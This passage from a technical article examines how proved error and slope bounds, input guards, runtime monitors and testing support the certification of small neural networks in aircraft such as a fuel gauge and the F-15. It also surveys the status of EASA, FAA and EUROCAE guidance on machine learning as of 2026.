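The guard can clip a reading to the nearest limit or reject it. Clipping is safe when the true tilt is inside the domain and only sensor error pushes the reading outside. If the true tilt is 9.95 degrees and the sensor reports 10.05, clipping to 10 reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.05 degrees.

If the true tilt is 13 degrees, clipping makes the network return the correction for 10 degrees. That correction is still within the value bound of 301 kg, but it may be inaccurate, because nobody has shown how much the correct value changes between 10 and 13 degrees. The gauge should clip readings less than 0.1 degree outside the domain and reject the rest, perhaps by warning the crew that the fuel reading is unreliable.

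Small implementation details can make the guard fail. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater or less than a limit is false, so a guard that clips only when such a test is true passes the value on to the network. A safer guard accepts a reading only if it is at least the lower limit and at most the upper one.

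The F-15 network had a more complicated guard. Its software clipped Mach number to between 0.2 and 1.6 and altitude to between 5,000 and 50,000 feet. Clipping to fixed limits never moves two inputs further apart, so the network's slope bound still applies. But the upper limit on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, depended on Mach number and altitude. It was 20 degrees if the Mach number was at most 0.85 or the altitude was at least 25,000 feet, and 14 degrees otherwise.

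When an aircraft flying at Mach 1 with an angle of attack of 20 degrees descended through 25,000 feet, the angle that the guard passed to the network jumped from 20 to 14 degrees. The network was continuous, but the guard and network together generally were not, so a slope bound for the network alone would not have covered the combination. Engineers have to include the guard in the analysis or treat its switching boundary separately.

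### What the mathematics does not supply

The argument for the fuel gauge has several premises that no proof about the network can establish.

The table must be accurate to within 15 kg. Zakrzewski's equivalence argument transfers both confidence in the table and the table's errors to the network. In this example, the table accounts for half of the total error. Evidence for the table's accuracy has to come from measurements of the real tank.

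The tolerated error and the input domain must suit the hazard. The 35 kg limit depends on how much reserve fuel the aircraft carries and on the errors in the rest of the gauge. A harmless-looking input limit can also be wrong. Mackall and colleagues point out that requiring altitude to be at least zero could be dangerous for an aircraft flying in Death Valley, part of which is below sea level. They also mention the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft, which was lost because of inconsistent units. If the software supplied the tilt in radians instead of degrees, a proof about the formula would still be correct, but it would apply to the wrong inputs.

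The sensor must work as specified. If it sticks at zero while the aircraft tilts by 5 degrees, the network returns no correction when it should return one of about 300 kg. The zero reading is inside the domain, so the guard does not flag it. Kurd and Kelly's definition does not count it as a faulty input either, because it covers only inputs outside the specified set. Comparing two independent sensors could detect the stuck sensor.

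The software must also use the weights the engineer analysed. Mackall and colleagues recommend checking that loading the weights onto the aircraft does not alter them. Memory faults can change them later, so the software may need to repeat the check in flight.

Finally, the safety case must justify trusting the program that calculated the bound. In aviation, tool qualification means showing that a program is reliable enough for its output to replace a check that engineers would otherwise make. Verifiers have produced false proofs, so a clean record in a competition is not enough to justify that trust. A small program that checks a recorded proof may be easier to qualify than the large one that finds it.

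### How aviation authorities treat this evidence

European rules for machine learning in aviation were still at the proposal stage in September 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal in November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of 10 September.

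Until then, applicants use EASA's concept papers, which describe what the agency expects. The second issue, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds more highly automated operations and more kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise EASA's objectives from the perspective of the aircraft industry, where all three work. Several of these objectives are relevant to bounds:

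- Applicants must give measurable limits on how well the network generalises, meaning how well it performs on data outside the training set.
- They must show that the network remains stable under small changes in its inputs and in unusual conditions.
- They must show that converting the trained network into onboard software does not degrade its behaviour.
- If they want credit for the training process, they must qualify the training tools.

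A generalisation limit usually applies to the average error on data from the same source as the training data. A proved error bound is stronger, because an error that never exceeds 4.9 kg cannot average more than 4.9 kg, however often each input occurs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list robustness guarantees among the possible evidence, but describe formal methods for neural networks as still being explored.

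A bound can also reduce the need to trust the training tools. A program calculates it from the final weights, so it holds even if faulty training software produced them. This fits EASA's preference for relying on the training environment as little as possible.

Even an excellent bound doesn't qualify a neural network for the most critical aviation functions. Aviation standards assign each component a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if training uses labelled examples and finishes before deployment.

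The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual applications. One, from Cofer's employer Collins Aerospace, recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D, where errors have minor effects, and described the network, its training data, its intended operating conditions and its test results. The FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complied with the rules, but did not relax the requirements even though the network was only one component. The original algorithm could also serve as the reference function for a proved error bound on a network like this.

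The FAA has also described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements: precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. An error bound could support a precision requirement, and a slope bound could support a sensitivity requirement. Neither bound shows that the training data cover the operating conditions, although a bound over the whole domain makes gaps in the data less dangerous.

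EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the standards body SAE International are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The group's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, invented the grid methods described earlier.

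According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They also report the FAA's concern that the standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished network too little. Proved bounds could help with that evaluation, since they describe the finished network directly.

One relevant standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is already in force outside aviation. Published in August 2023, it gives a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness. It could guide the slope-bound part of a safety case. But a robust network can still be inaccurate, so the fuel gauge would also need its error bound.

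A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. An engineer who proposes a proof today can therefore expect to negotiate how much weight it is given as evidence.

### Is a proof worth the effort?

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Coverage therefore can't show when a network has been tested enough, which is one practical reason to prove bounds. A proof over the whole domain covers every input for the property proved.

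Critics can reply that the specification is usually a larger source of error than the network. In the fuel gauge, the network contributes only 4.9 kg of the 29.8 kg total. Halving its error would reduce the total by less than 3 kg, while halving the table's error would reduce it by 7.5 kg. Once the bound is good enough, improving the calibration helps more than tightening the bound further.

But without a proof, the engineer doesn't know that the network contributes only 4.9 kg. A narrow bump like the one in g would add 1,000 kg, and every test on the grid could miss it. The proof is valuable mainly because it rules out such large errors. The objection is much stronger, however, for a camera system that recognises runways, because there is no reference function to measure the error against.

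Bounds can also be correct but too loose, as the 50 kg total showed. The engineer can then split the domain, use another method or retrain the network. Someone under pressure might instead raise the tolerated error until the available bound passes. To prevent this, the safety assessment should set that limit before anyone calculates the bound.

Run-time monitors can give some of the same guarantees as proved bounds with much less work. Two comparisons after the network can clip its output to between −301 and 301 kg, whatever the weights are. Kurd and Kelly mention output monitors as a way to prevent hazardous outputs. If the only hazard is an output outside a fixed range and the clip is reliable, a proved value bound adds little beyond showing that the clip will rarely or never interfere with normal operation.

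Clipping does not make the output accurate. The network could return 300 kg when the right correction is −300 kg, and the clip would let it through. A monitor could catch this by comparing the output with a reference, but if the reference is the full table, storing it on board might defeat the purpose of replacing it with a network.

A smaller table saves memory but lets larger errors through. If the monitor stores only five entries, at x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and interpolates between them, the correct network differs from this coarse table by up to 68 kg. The alarm threshold must be at least that high to avoid false alarms. At that threshold, a faulty output could differ from the full table by up to 134 kg without setting off the alarm. The monitor therefore can't replace the 4.9 kg bound, but it can detect some large errors caused by damaged memory. The proof doesn't cover those errors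 because it assumes the weights are correct.

Statistical testing is the alternative for networks with too many inputs for a proof, and it also suits requirements about how often failures occur. Tests on real equipment reveal problems that a proof about the network cannot, such as slow software, wrong units or a badly connected sensor. Mackall and colleagues recommend simulations with flight hardware, tests of input failures and evaluations by pilots. These tests are necessary with or without a proof. For networks as small as the F-15's, a grid is quick to run, so leaving out the proof would save very little time.
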